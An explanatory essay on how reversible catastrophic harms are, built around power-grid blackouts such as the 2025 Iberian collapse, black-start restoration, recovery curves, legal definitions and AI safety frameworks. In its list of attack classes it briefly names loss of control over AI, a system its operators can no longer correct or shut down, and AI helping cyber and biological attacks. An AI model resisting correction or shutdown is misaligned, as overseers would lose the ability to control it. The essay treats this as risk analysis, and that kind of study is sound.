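# Degrees of irreversibility in catastrophic harm, from blackouts to extinction

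## Power grids, attack classes and open-weight models

Catastrophic harms differ in how completely people can repair them and how long the repair takes. A nationwide blackout can end by the next day. If a country loses several of its largest transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order for one site, replacing them can take years. Human extinction cannot be repaired, because nobody would be left to do it.

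The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is an example of short-lived harm. At 12:33 on 28 April, the power systems of both mainlands collapsed. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the official summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was the most severe blackout on the European system in over twenty years. The trade publication Power Peak Digest reported that the transmission network was restored at 00:22 that night in Portugal and at 04:00 in Spain. Some users waited longer. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, as summarised in *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* on the analysts' site WattClarity, supply was fully restored at 14:36 on 29 April, twenty-six hours after the collapse.

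The difference between a day-long blackout and a permanent loss matters to anyone deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose a society accepts a 1 per cent chance each year of a blackout that lasts a day. Over a century it should expect to lose about one day of supply, and it can put a price on that day and compare it with the cost of a stronger grid. Averaging makes sense here because ordinary years follow the bad ones. If the society accepted the same yearly chance of extinction, its probability of surviving the century would be about 37 per cent (0.99^100), and extinction in any year would also mean losing all the years after it.

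People also learn from blackouts. After a large one in the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the causes and issued 46 recommendations in *August 14th Blackout* (2004). A European panel of 49 experts did similar work after the Iberian collapse. Such learning requires survivors who can act on what they find. It is still possible when repairs take years, but meanwhile people must live without the lost machines and with less margin for a second failure.

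In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and "existential risk" as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Every existential risk is catastrophic by these definitions, but the survivors of a catastrophe that kills millions may still be able to recover. Chin also sorts AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent and reach. Reversibility is not one of them, although two of the earlier schemes Chin reviews include it. Power grids are a good case for studying reversibility because they have failed in many ways and recovered at very different speeds.

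### How a power grid works

A grid carries electricity from power stations to the people who use it. In North America, stations generate at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, and transformers, which change the voltage of alternating current, raise it to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance transmission. The higher voltage reduces the energy lost as heat. A line that carries the same power at ten times the voltage needs only a tenth of the current, and because heating rises with the square of the current, it wastes about a hundredth as much energy. High-voltage lines meet at substations, which hold transformers and circuit breakers, the heavy switches that disconnect a line. Near towns and factories, more transformers lower the voltage again, to 120 and 240 volts for most North American homes. Bulk power therefore has to pass through large transformers at both ends of its transmission.

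The United States has more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line and 145 million electricity customers, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016). Three large networks, called interconnections, cover the country outside Alaska and Hawaii and exchange only limited power. Within each one, the lines form a mesh that gives power several routes to most places, so the failure of one line or plant need not interrupt anyone's supply.

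Control-centre staff monitor the grid day and night, mainly to match supply to demand from second to second, because grids store little electricity compared with what they carry. Most generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. They slow down when users draw more power than the turbines supply, because the shortfall comes out of their energy of rotation, and speed up when users draw less. Operators can therefore read the balance from the frequency of the current, nominally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. A large deviation causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades. When the frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which engineers call load shedding.

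To keep voltage stable, grid operators must also balance reactive power, which flows back and forth as alternating current builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers. A shortage makes the voltage sag and can cause it to collapse. A surplus raises the voltage, in bad cases beyond what the insulation can withstand. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances on a heavily loaded grid, so operators have to correct an imbalance near where it occurs, using generators or special devices at substations.

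Operators also cannot choose which line the power takes without control devices that are too expensive for general use. Current divides among all the available paths, and more of it flows through those with less resistance. When a line goes out of service, its load shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, even if they lack the capacity to carry it. Operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to stay within safe limits after losing its single most important line or generator. After an actual loss, the North American rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most thirty minutes to make the system able to withstand another.

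### What a cascade is

A cascade is a series of automatic disconnections that spreads over a widening area, with each one making the next more likely. It begins with protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on a line and open the circuit breakers when the readings indicate a short circuit. The most common type divides voltage by current and trips the line if the result is too low. A short circuit gives a low result because current is high and voltage is low, but a severe overload on a line with no fault also gives a low result. The relay then disconnects that line too, and its load shifts to other lines.

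The blackout of August 2003 began slowly. Overhead lines in northern Ohio touched trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not cut back far enough, while a failed alarm system left its control room poorly informed. Lines started dropping out at 15:05. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, and after that nobody could have stopped the process. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

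But the cascade stopped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and that the dense high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. The northeast, cut off from its neighbours, broke into smaller electrical islands. Some of these had roughly as much generation as demand, which is why most of New England kept its power.

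Excess voltage drove the Iberian cascade, which took seconds. According to the ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces a second later. Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered the protection systems that disconnected other generators. Spanish operators had more equipment in reserve that could have absorbed the surplus reactive power, but they switched it by hand and had no time to connect it. Load shedding started automatically in both countries but could not help, because it corrects a shortage of power rather than excess voltage. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

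Both events spread as equipment disconnected before it could burn out. A cascade can therefore black out a very large area but leave most of the hardware fit to restart, so the size of a blackout is a poor guide to how long recovery will take.

### The classes of attack

Accidents caused both of those blackouts. Deliberate attacks can do the same kind of damage or far worse, and it helps to group them into attack classes according to the means by which they do harm. Six classes matter here, and AI might add something different to each:

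- Cyberattacks, on software and the machines it controls. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper, warns that AI tools could let even novices automate the search for software flaws and coordinate attacks at scale, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts it in its discussion of attack and defence.
- Physical sabotage, of substations for example. AI might give a small group planning skills that it lacks, although somebody or something still has to reach the site.
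- Biological attacks, through the release of a pathogen. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that sufficiently capable models might quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while defence would take years.
- Nuclear attacks. AI might add false or hurried warnings to the decisions of states that already have warheads.
- Climate-altering attacks, meaning deliberate and harmful interference with the climate on a large scale. AI might make such a scheme easier to design and run, though this is the most speculative entry on the list.
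- Loss of control over AI. Here AI adds the actor itself, a system whose operators can no longer correct it or shut it down.

The last class is only loosely an "attack", since it need not involve a human attacker, but it belongs on the list because it could do as much harm as any of the others. Chin instead groups biological and nuclear weapons with chemical and radiological ones, reasoning that each case starts with a malicious person misusing a capable model. That grouping is reasonable for preventing misuse, but it is too broad for studying recovery because a pathogen, unlike a warhead, can keep multiplying after its release.

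### Open-weight models

How easily an attacker can get help from AI depends partly on how developers release their models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the developer sets them through long and expensive training. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can sell access, watch for abuse and cut off a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, copy and change the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" in *Beyond the Binary* because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code that others would need to rebuild the model.

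Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training and can remove the developer's safeguards. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident. Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models despite a licence that prohibited it.

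Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whether or not any harm follows. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies still work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so its warnings do not come from opponents of open models.

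The same framework also discusses the benefits of open-weight models at length. Researchers can study a model's internals, which they cannot do when they access it through a company's servers. Organisations with sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

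Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban.

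Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that supporters of open release often make a similar argument, that broad access lets more people audit systems and find weaknesses together.

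A stronger and more general claim, which builds on this argument, is that society can tolerate the open release of capable models if there is average parity, meaning that new capabilities help defenders about as much as attackers on average across many attacks. The gains to defence would then offset the gains to attack.

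## What makes a harm irreversible

The argument from average parity adds up the results of many attacks, which works only if gains in one place can make up for losses in another. Whether they can depends partly on how long each loss lasts. Most harms fit one of three degrees. A harm is recoverable if the lost function returns within about a year, even though the deaths and spending can't be undone. It is multi-year if repair takes longer because something essential is slow to replace, but full recovery is still possible. It is permanent if the lost function or potential never returns, no matter how much anyone spends.

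A harm's place on this scale depends on the recovery need that takes longest to meet. A harm is recoverable if crews can repair the damage with people and parts they already have or can soon get. It is multi-year if they must wait years for a machine that few factories build, and permanent if recovery needs something that nobody can ever supply again.

The one-year line is only a convention, since a repair that takes eleven months differs little from one that takes thirteen. But multi-year and permanent harms differ in kind, because no amount of money, labour or patience can repair a permanent harm.

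Permanence is harder to establish than recovery, which people can observe once it happens. Calling a harm permanent is a prediction that what was lost will never return, and it needs a reason, for example that everyone who would have rebuilt is dead. Such predictions can be wrong. Zoologists thought the coelacanth, a large deep-sea fish, had died out with the dinosaurs until a trawler caught one off South Africa in 1938.

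### What a judgement of reversibility has to specify

Nobody can say whether a harm is reversible without specifying what was lost, for whom, by when it must return and to what level. Take an invented case. A fire destroys one of the two large transformers in a substation and kills a technician. The utility reroutes power over other lines, and after two days the whole town has electricity again. The new transformer arrives three years later. A bakery that lost its stock in the outage never reopens. The same fire did harm of all three degrees:

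| What was lost | For whom | Level to restore | Time needed | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | The town | Normal service | Two days | Recoverable |
| Spare capacity | The utility and its customers | Ability to lose a transformer without an outage | Three years | Multi-year |
| The bakery | Its owner | The same business | Never | Permanent |
| A life | The technician | None possible | Never | Permanent |

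Whether a harm is reversible also depends on how soon recovery must come. A two-day blackout is short for a town, but a patient at home on a ventilator with eight hours of battery power needs electricity back before the battery runs out. If the patient dies on the first night, restoring power on the second day cannot undo that harm.

A power grid can resume service long before it is fully repaired. Service restoration returns supply to users, often by rerouting or with temporary equipment. Full repair replaces everything destroyed, so that the system regains its old capacity and safety margin. The two almost coincide after a blackout that leaves the hardware intact, but they can be years apart after physical damage. In the meantime, customers notice nothing unusual, although the next failure may cut them off again. Any statement that a grid "recovered" in two days should therefore specify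 service restoration or full repair.

A harm can be severe, costly or slow to repair without being irreversible. The blackout of August 2003 cut off electricity to tens of millions of people, but they got it back. An irreversible harm can also be minor, such as the permanent loss of a bakery, which matters to very few people. Cost is an especially poor guide to irreversibility, because a harm that is expensive to repair can still be repaired, while a permanent loss may involve no repair costs at all.

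### Three hard cases

A blackout that kills people is irreversible for them, even though the society can recover. Calling the blackout "recoverable" means only that the society's electricity came back, not that the deaths mattered less or that later benefits made up for them. Deaths can also make a harm permanent for the society, but only if the survivors can neither do what the dead did nor train others to do it.

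A rebuilt city is harder to classify, because its destruction can correctly be called either multi-year or permanent, depending on which loss is counted. German forces destroyed Warsaw's Old Town in 1944, and after the war Polish builders reconstructed it, partly from old paintings and drawings. The loss of a city centre where people could live and trade was multi-year, but the loss of the original medieval buildings, or of the community that had lived in them, was permanent.

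A harm that takes three centuries to recover from is the hardest to classify. It is not permanent by the definition, because the lost function does return. But "multi-year" suggests a wait for slow deliveries, and about ten generations would live and die before this recovery was complete. Greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries are hard to classify for the same reason. It seems best to state how long such a harm lasts and to specify that it is permanent for everyone alive when it happens, though not for humanity.

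A longer recovery is also more likely to fail. Suppose that each year of rebuilding brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a second disaster that ends the recovery for good. A three-year recovery then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, and a 300-year recovery has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^300). So a harm that people could in principle repair over centuries carries a substantial risk of becoming permanent.

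### The recovery curve

Engineers describe the return of a service with a recovery curve. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service available at time t, so that Q is 1 on an ordinary day and 0 in a total outage. After a sudden shock at time t₀ the curve drops, and it climbs back to 1 at some later time t₁. The area between the curve and the level Q = 1 is the lost service:

L = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

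If time is measured in hours, L is the number of hours a total outage would have to last to lose the same amount of service. Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced the measure in 2003 in work on how communities withstand earthquakes, and they expressed Q as a percentage.

In a total outage lasting 16 hours, 1 − Q equals 1 throughout, so the lost service is 16 full-outage hours. If a grid falls 10 per cent short of demand for 18 months, or 13,140 hours, the lost service is a tenth of that, about 1,310 full-outage hours. The shortfall loses about eighty times as much service as the outage, although the outage would get far more attention.

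The shortfall is not necessarily eighty times worse, because the integral gives every missing unit of electricity the same weight and some units matter much more than others. During a 10 per cent shortfall, a utility can ask factories to cut their use and keep hospitals and water pumps running. A total outage stops everything that has no backup. A total outage of almost 55 days would have the same area as the 18-month shortfall and would surely kill many more people. A description of a loss should therefore give its depth and duration as well as its area. It should also include a second curve for the system's capacity, because Q returns to 1 when users have their supply back, perhaps years before full repair.

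A permanent loss has no t₁ because service never returns to 1. If service falls to zero and stays there, the lost service after T hours is T, which grows without limit. A small permanent loss also grows without limit. A grid that stays 5 per cent short for ever loses another 438 full-outage hours every year. After three years it has lost as much as the 18-month shortfall, and given enough time it will exceed any temporary loss.

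To get a finite total, an analyst must choose either a horizon, after which losses no longer count, or a discount rate, which gives later losses less weight. With a 50-year horizon, a permanent total loss and a total loss that ends after three centuries both count as 50 years of lost service.

Discounting can also make a permanent loss count for little more than a long temporary one. If service t years from now has the weight e^(−rt), where r is the yearly discount rate, a permanent total loss equals 1/r years of full service. At 3 per cent that is about 33 years, only about four times the 8.6 years for a total loss that lasts ten years. At the same rate, a three-century loss and a permanent one differ by roughly a hundredth of one per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the permanent loss comes to 1,000 years and counts about a hundred times as much as the ten-year one. An analyst who chooses a rate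 of 3 per cent is therefore in effect assuming that permanence hardly matters. Whether permanent losses deserve extra weight is a question about values, which can't be answered from the curve.

### Irreversibility in law and philosophy

Lawyers have used the word "irreversible" for decades without agreeing on a meaning. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Because of the "or", this covers serious damage even if people can repair it and, on a literal reading, irreversible damage even if it is minor.

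Sunstein wrote in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that the idea of irreversibility "remains poorly defined". Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible. Spain and Portugal will never get back the hours they spent without power on 28 April 2025. The three degrees avoid this problem because they are based on whether a function returns, and electricity supply can return after a blackout.

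In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein discusses two ways to define irreversibility more precisely. The first comes from environmental economics and ties irreversibility to option value, the value of keeping choices open while the future is uncertain. The second focuses on the "qualitatively distinctive and even unique nature of certain losses".

Neither option value nor uniqueness matches permanent harm exactly. Option value depends on the prospect of learning something useful before choosing. If everyone already knew what a loss would involve, waiting for information would gain nothing, yet the loss could still be permanent. Option value also belongs to decisions more than to harms. Publishing a model's weights, for example, permanently closes off a choice, even if nobody ever misuses the model. Uniqueness explains why the rebuilt Old Town is not the old one, but electricity is not unique,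 and a society that lost it for ever would still have suffered a permanent harm.

A later formulation, in Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), comes closer. Sunstein calls some losses irreparable in the sense that nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or that whatever can be done "is not enough". Saying what would be enough requires choosing the level of restoration, one of the four things any judgement of reversibility must specify. Sunstein adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. This is a problem when officials decide on behalf of victims that a community has recovered.

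Sunstein also separates irreversibility from scale, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a precautionary principle for each. Under the first, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst outcome if it would be catastrophic. The separation makes sense because a harm can have either property alone. The extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible but not catastrophic, and a country may be able to rebuild after a disaster that kills a million people.

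### Permanence in AI safety rules

Most AI safety rules separate severity from permanence less carefully. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its models, defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Permanence appears only among the five criteria that decide which capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (the outcome was not achievable with older tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

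The fifth criterion also contains an "or", so a harm that people feel at once satisfies it even if they can repair all of the harm. A sudden blackout would therefore meet this criterion however quickly it ended, and would need to meet only the other four.

OpenAI calls a harm "irremediable" if it becomes "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate", so the harm need not be permanent. A pandemic that nobody could halt would fit that description, even if society returned to normal a few years later. OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement separately partly because it considers a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities a "potentially irremediable" risk.

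OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security, but do not mention a new definition of severe harm. In September the company still used the framework to rate its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

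California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with it, again uses thresholds for deaths and dollars, but much lower ones. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The definition contains no test of permanence, so an incident that kills 51 people falls into the same category as one that kills everybody. That is defensible for a threshold meant to trigger a duty. But when OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards, and does not list reversibility as a separate factor.

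The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives permanence a more explicit role. It tells developers what to consider when they look for systemic risks that the code doesn't already name. One factor, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, is whether the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse. Chin lists it alongside others such as high velocity and asymmetric impact, so reversibility is only one of several factors developers must consider. The phrase "difficult or impossible" also covers both harm that lasts for years and harm that is permanent, without distinguishing between them.

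Irreversibility also affects how soon developers must report an incident. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The quoted phrase comes from the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on serious incidents.

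This time the connective is "and", which narrows the rule a great deal. If an AI model had caused the Iberian blackout, a literal reader could argue that the two-day deadline did not apply, because both countries' transmission networks were working again within sixteen hours. In other cases, a developer could hardly know within two days whether a disruption was irreversible. The Commission's draft may help, since it explains irreversibility in terms of physical infrastructure, according to a summary by Standard Intelligence. On that reading, a destroyed transformer would presumably count even though it can be replaced, so "irreversible" would include multi-year harm. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

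The code also requires a final report within 60 days after the developer has "resolved" an incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to assess and reduce the risks and to rectify the harm, "if possible". An incident can therefore count as resolved even when the harm is permanent.

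## Blackouts that leave equipment intact, and how a dead grid is restarted

The Iberian transmission networks recovered within sixteen hours mainly because protective relays had disconnected the machines before anything could burn. A power station that has only tripped needs checks and a restart, which normally take hours or days, whereas replacing a transformer can take years.

Engineers have to compromise over how sensitive to make the relays, because tight limits protect machines but disconnect them in disturbances they could have survived, while looser limits keep the grid together but put more stress on the machines. Spanish rules required a generator on the 400-kilovolt network to stay connected at 440 kilovolts for at least an hour, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator's own account. Some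 plants tripped earlier. The trade site Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable requirements. Those trips protected equipment that should have withstood the voltage, and they helped cause the blackout.

Relays also stopped the collapse from spreading to France. They cut the alternating-current lines across the Pyrenees once the Iberian generators had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and France lost only 7 megawatts of demand, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The separation also helped Spain by leaving a live grid next door from which to restart.

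### A black start, step by step

Most power stations can't start without electricity. A large gas or coal plant needs it for pumps, fans, lubrication and controls, and normally takes it from the grid. If the whole grid is dead, operators must draw power from a neighbouring grid or carry out a black start, which begins with the few stations that need no outside supply. These are often hydroelectric, since a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the water gates and magnetise the rotor. Some gas turbines also have diesel engines to start them.

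Control-room staff first open breakers across the dead network, so that the first generator does not have to supply a whole country's lines and customers at once. Then they order the self-starting stations to begin. A healthy hydro unit can be running within minutes, but operators seldom use self-starting units to restart a grid, so they may not discover a fault in the diesel engine or the voltage regulator until a blackout. Another attempt can take from an hour to most of an afternoon. Larger plants also need fuel, which many Texas power stations could not get in February 2021.

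Next comes a line from the self-starting station to a bigger plant. Energising it is awkward because an idle line pushes the voltage up. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains the physics for lay readers. A line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, while its inductance consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, as Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, sets out. The surplus is therefore roughly

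Q = aV² − bI²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and a and b are constants that grow with the line's length. With hardly any current, only the first term matters. A hundred kilometres of idle 400-kilovolt line produces about 60 megavars, the unit of reactive power, which is more than a small hydro unit can absorb. Engineers can start at reduced voltage, choose shorter lines, or connect shunt reactors, which are coils that consume the surplus. If the voltage still climbs too far, the line trips. Closing it again may take only minutes, but if the generator trips too, the crew loses an hour or more.

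Once the bigger plant is running, the operator adds customers in small blocks. A new block slows the generators until their turbines can respond, and the frequency at first falls at the rate

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the added load, S the capacity of the running generators, and H the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply full output. *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a set of slides from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, lists three 46-megawatt hydro units at Portugal's Castelo do Bode plant. If H is 3 seconds for these units, connecting a 7-megawatt block of load, enough for a few thousand homes, makes the frequency fall by about 0.4 hertz a second. The turbines have less than two and a half seconds to respond before the frequency reaches 49 hertz, where Spain's automatic load shedding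 starts. On the full Iberian grid, the same block would have had well under a hundredth of the effect.

American operators commonly limit a block to 5 per cent of the capacity already running, which is 7 megawatts in this example. The permitted block grows as more generators join, so a black start is slow at first and then speeds up. But operators don't know exactly how much power a block will draw. After hours without power, refrigerators and heaters all switch on together, and a district can draw twice its usual load or more. Rooftop solar panels make a block draw less than expected, because they reconnect by themselves some minutes after the voltage returns, and the operator often can neither see nor control them. A bad misjudgement can black out everything restored so far, which may have taken an hour or an afternoon.

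A small live grid of this kind is called an island. Operators usually build several at once so that a failure in one does not stop the rest. In each island, one station holds the frequency while the others follow instructions. If two stations both corrected the frequency, they could work against each other and make it swing.

To join two islands, staff match the frequency, voltage and timing of the waves on both sides of an open breaker before they close it. A badly timed connection sends a large current through both islands and can damage a generator's shaft, so a relay normally blocks the breaker from closing until the two sides nearly match. The wait is usually a matter of minutes. If the connection fails after the breaker closes, both islands may go dead, and crews then have to spend several hours rebuilding them.

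A restart is easier with power from a large neighbouring grid. Its frequency barely changes when crews reconnect a block of load, and its generators can absorb the reactive power from the first lines energised. If the tie-line has a fault or the neighbour has no spare power, crews have to keep rebuilding from small, isolated sections of the grid, which can add many hours.

### Why batteries set a deadline

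The restart also depends on equipment that must work while the grid is dead. Batteries at each substation, kept charged by its normal supply, run the relays, the breaker controls and the links to the control centre. Utilities often size these batteries to last about eight hours, and longer at the most important sites. Control centres also have batteries, and usually diesel generators with limited fuel.

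Once a substation's battery is flat, control-centre staff can no longer monitor the site or operate its breakers. Energising it would be dangerous because its relays would not trip the breakers in a fault, so a crew has to drive there with a portable generator. If 600 substations have flat batteries and each of 50 crews can visit four a day, the visits alone take three days. A restart that would have taken sixteen hours with charged batteries could then take most of a week, even though no equipment is broken. Failed restart attempts early in a blackout are especially harmful because batteries run down at every site still waiting for power.

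### The Iberian collapse of 2025

The trouble in Spain started half an hour before the blackout with oscillations, which are rhythmic swings in power, voltage and frequency across a grid. One began at 12:03, at 0.63 cycles a second, and lasted about five minutes. Red Eléctrica traced it to a single solar plant in Badajoz, probably to a fault in the plant's controls. Another followed at 12:19, at 0.21 cycles a second, as Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators reconnected lines, cut exports and set the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed flow. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the expert panel's presentation of its factual report. The rise follows from the equation for an idle line, because spreading less power over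 more lines reduces the current in each, and the lines then consume less reactive power.

By then Spain had few ways left to lower the voltage quickly. Bialek counts only ten conventional stations providing voltage support, few of them in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Red Eléctrica had called up another gas plant in Andalusia, but it needed an hour and a half to start and would not have been ready until 14:00.

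From 12:32:00 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and small wind and solar units cut another 208, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report. Most of the large plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as output fell, and the voltage rose further. After 57 seconds a transformer near Granada tripped, and the cascade began. Load shedding then made the overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers left the lines with even less current. The direct-current link to France was still exporting 1,000 megawatts when it cut out at 12:33:24. The system collapsed 84 seconds after the voltage had begun its final rise.

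Red Eléctrica and the European panel assign blame differently. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, stresses that conventional plants absorbed too little reactive power and that other generators tripped when they should not have. The panel accepts both points but also cites the hand-switched reactors and Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts on lines where the European norm was 420, which left almost no margin before plants disconnected. The panel's account deserves more trust on this because Red Eléctrica was judging its own work. Both reject the popular explanation that the grid had too little rotating mass. In the panel's simulations, more rotating mass would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

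### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04, according to the preliminary timeline ENTSO-E (2025) published in May. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydro stations began black starts, and by 15:30 eight islands were running.

In other regions, including Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, crews tried and failed to build up supply locally and had to bring it in from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine. The panel found that some self-starting units failed to start and that renewable plants the operators could not control had disturbed the islands. Telephone links also failed at distribution companies and power stations, so the transmission operators could not always reach the people they needed to instruct, even though their own voice systems kept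 working.

Spain, Portugal's only land neighbour, had also lost power, so Portugal had to begin restarting its grid without outside electricity. The operator, REN, requested black starts at 12:35 and 12:43 from Castelo do Bode and from Tapada do Outeiro, a gas plant, according to the trade journal PAC World. EPRI reports that the first two attempts failed. The plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, which left Portugal without a working island for more than three and a half hours. Portugal still recovered before Spain. Its network is much smaller, and power from Spain arrived over a tie-line at 18:36. The whole Portuguese transmission grid was back at 00:22. Without that tie-line, a few more failed starts could have brought the substation batteries close to their limit.

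The Spanish transmission grid followed at about 04:00, when all its substations had power again, but estimates of when Spain "recovered" differ because they count different things. By about 22:00 the previous evening, 62 per cent of the substations were live, and the plants and lines in service met almost half of demand, according to Modern Power Systems. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported 99.95 per cent of demand restored by 07:00. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the last restoration at around 17 hours after the blackout, EPRI gives 23, and the Spanish government's inquiry found 26. The 07:00 figure is the most useful for most purposes because it covers nearly all users and does not depend on the few restored last.

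If Spanish supply rose in a straight line from zero at 12:33 to half at 22:00, and then to nearly all at 07:00 the next morning, the lost service was roughly equal to a total outage of nine hours.

### Testing the restart

The European panel wants realistic tests of black start and island operation every three years. Crews should try different generator settings and connect real loads, such as hydro pumps or batteries. According to Digital Substation, a significant change to a plant's voltage regulator or protection should also lead to a test, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) says the same of major grid events. The tests need to be realistic because a generator that starts by itself at a scheduled time may still fail to energise a long line or stay stable when a town connects.

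The panel also recommends joint exercises at least every three years, clear rules for reconnecting solar plants, and 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. Twenty-four hours would have covered the restart of both transmission grids in 2025, but perhaps not a second full attempt in Spain. An EU code from 2017 already required 24 hours of backup power for voice links between grid operators and the other companies most important to a restart. The failures in 2025 suggest that not everyone whose help the operators needed had this backup. The new recommendations are voluntary, and monitoring them is outside the panel's mandate, so national regulators will have to decide whether the tests happen.

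### Québec in 1989 and the north-east in 2003

Earlier blackouts show how loosely the time to restoration depends on the amount of damage:

| Blackout | People affected | Hours to restoration | Equipment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, 13 March 1989 | About 6 million | 9 for 83 per cent of supply | Two power-station transformers, a shunt reactor and parts of the voltage-control equipment |
| North-eastern United States and Ontario, 14 August 2003 | About 50 million | Up to 96 in parts of the United States, with rotating cuts in Ontario for over a week | Little lasting damage |
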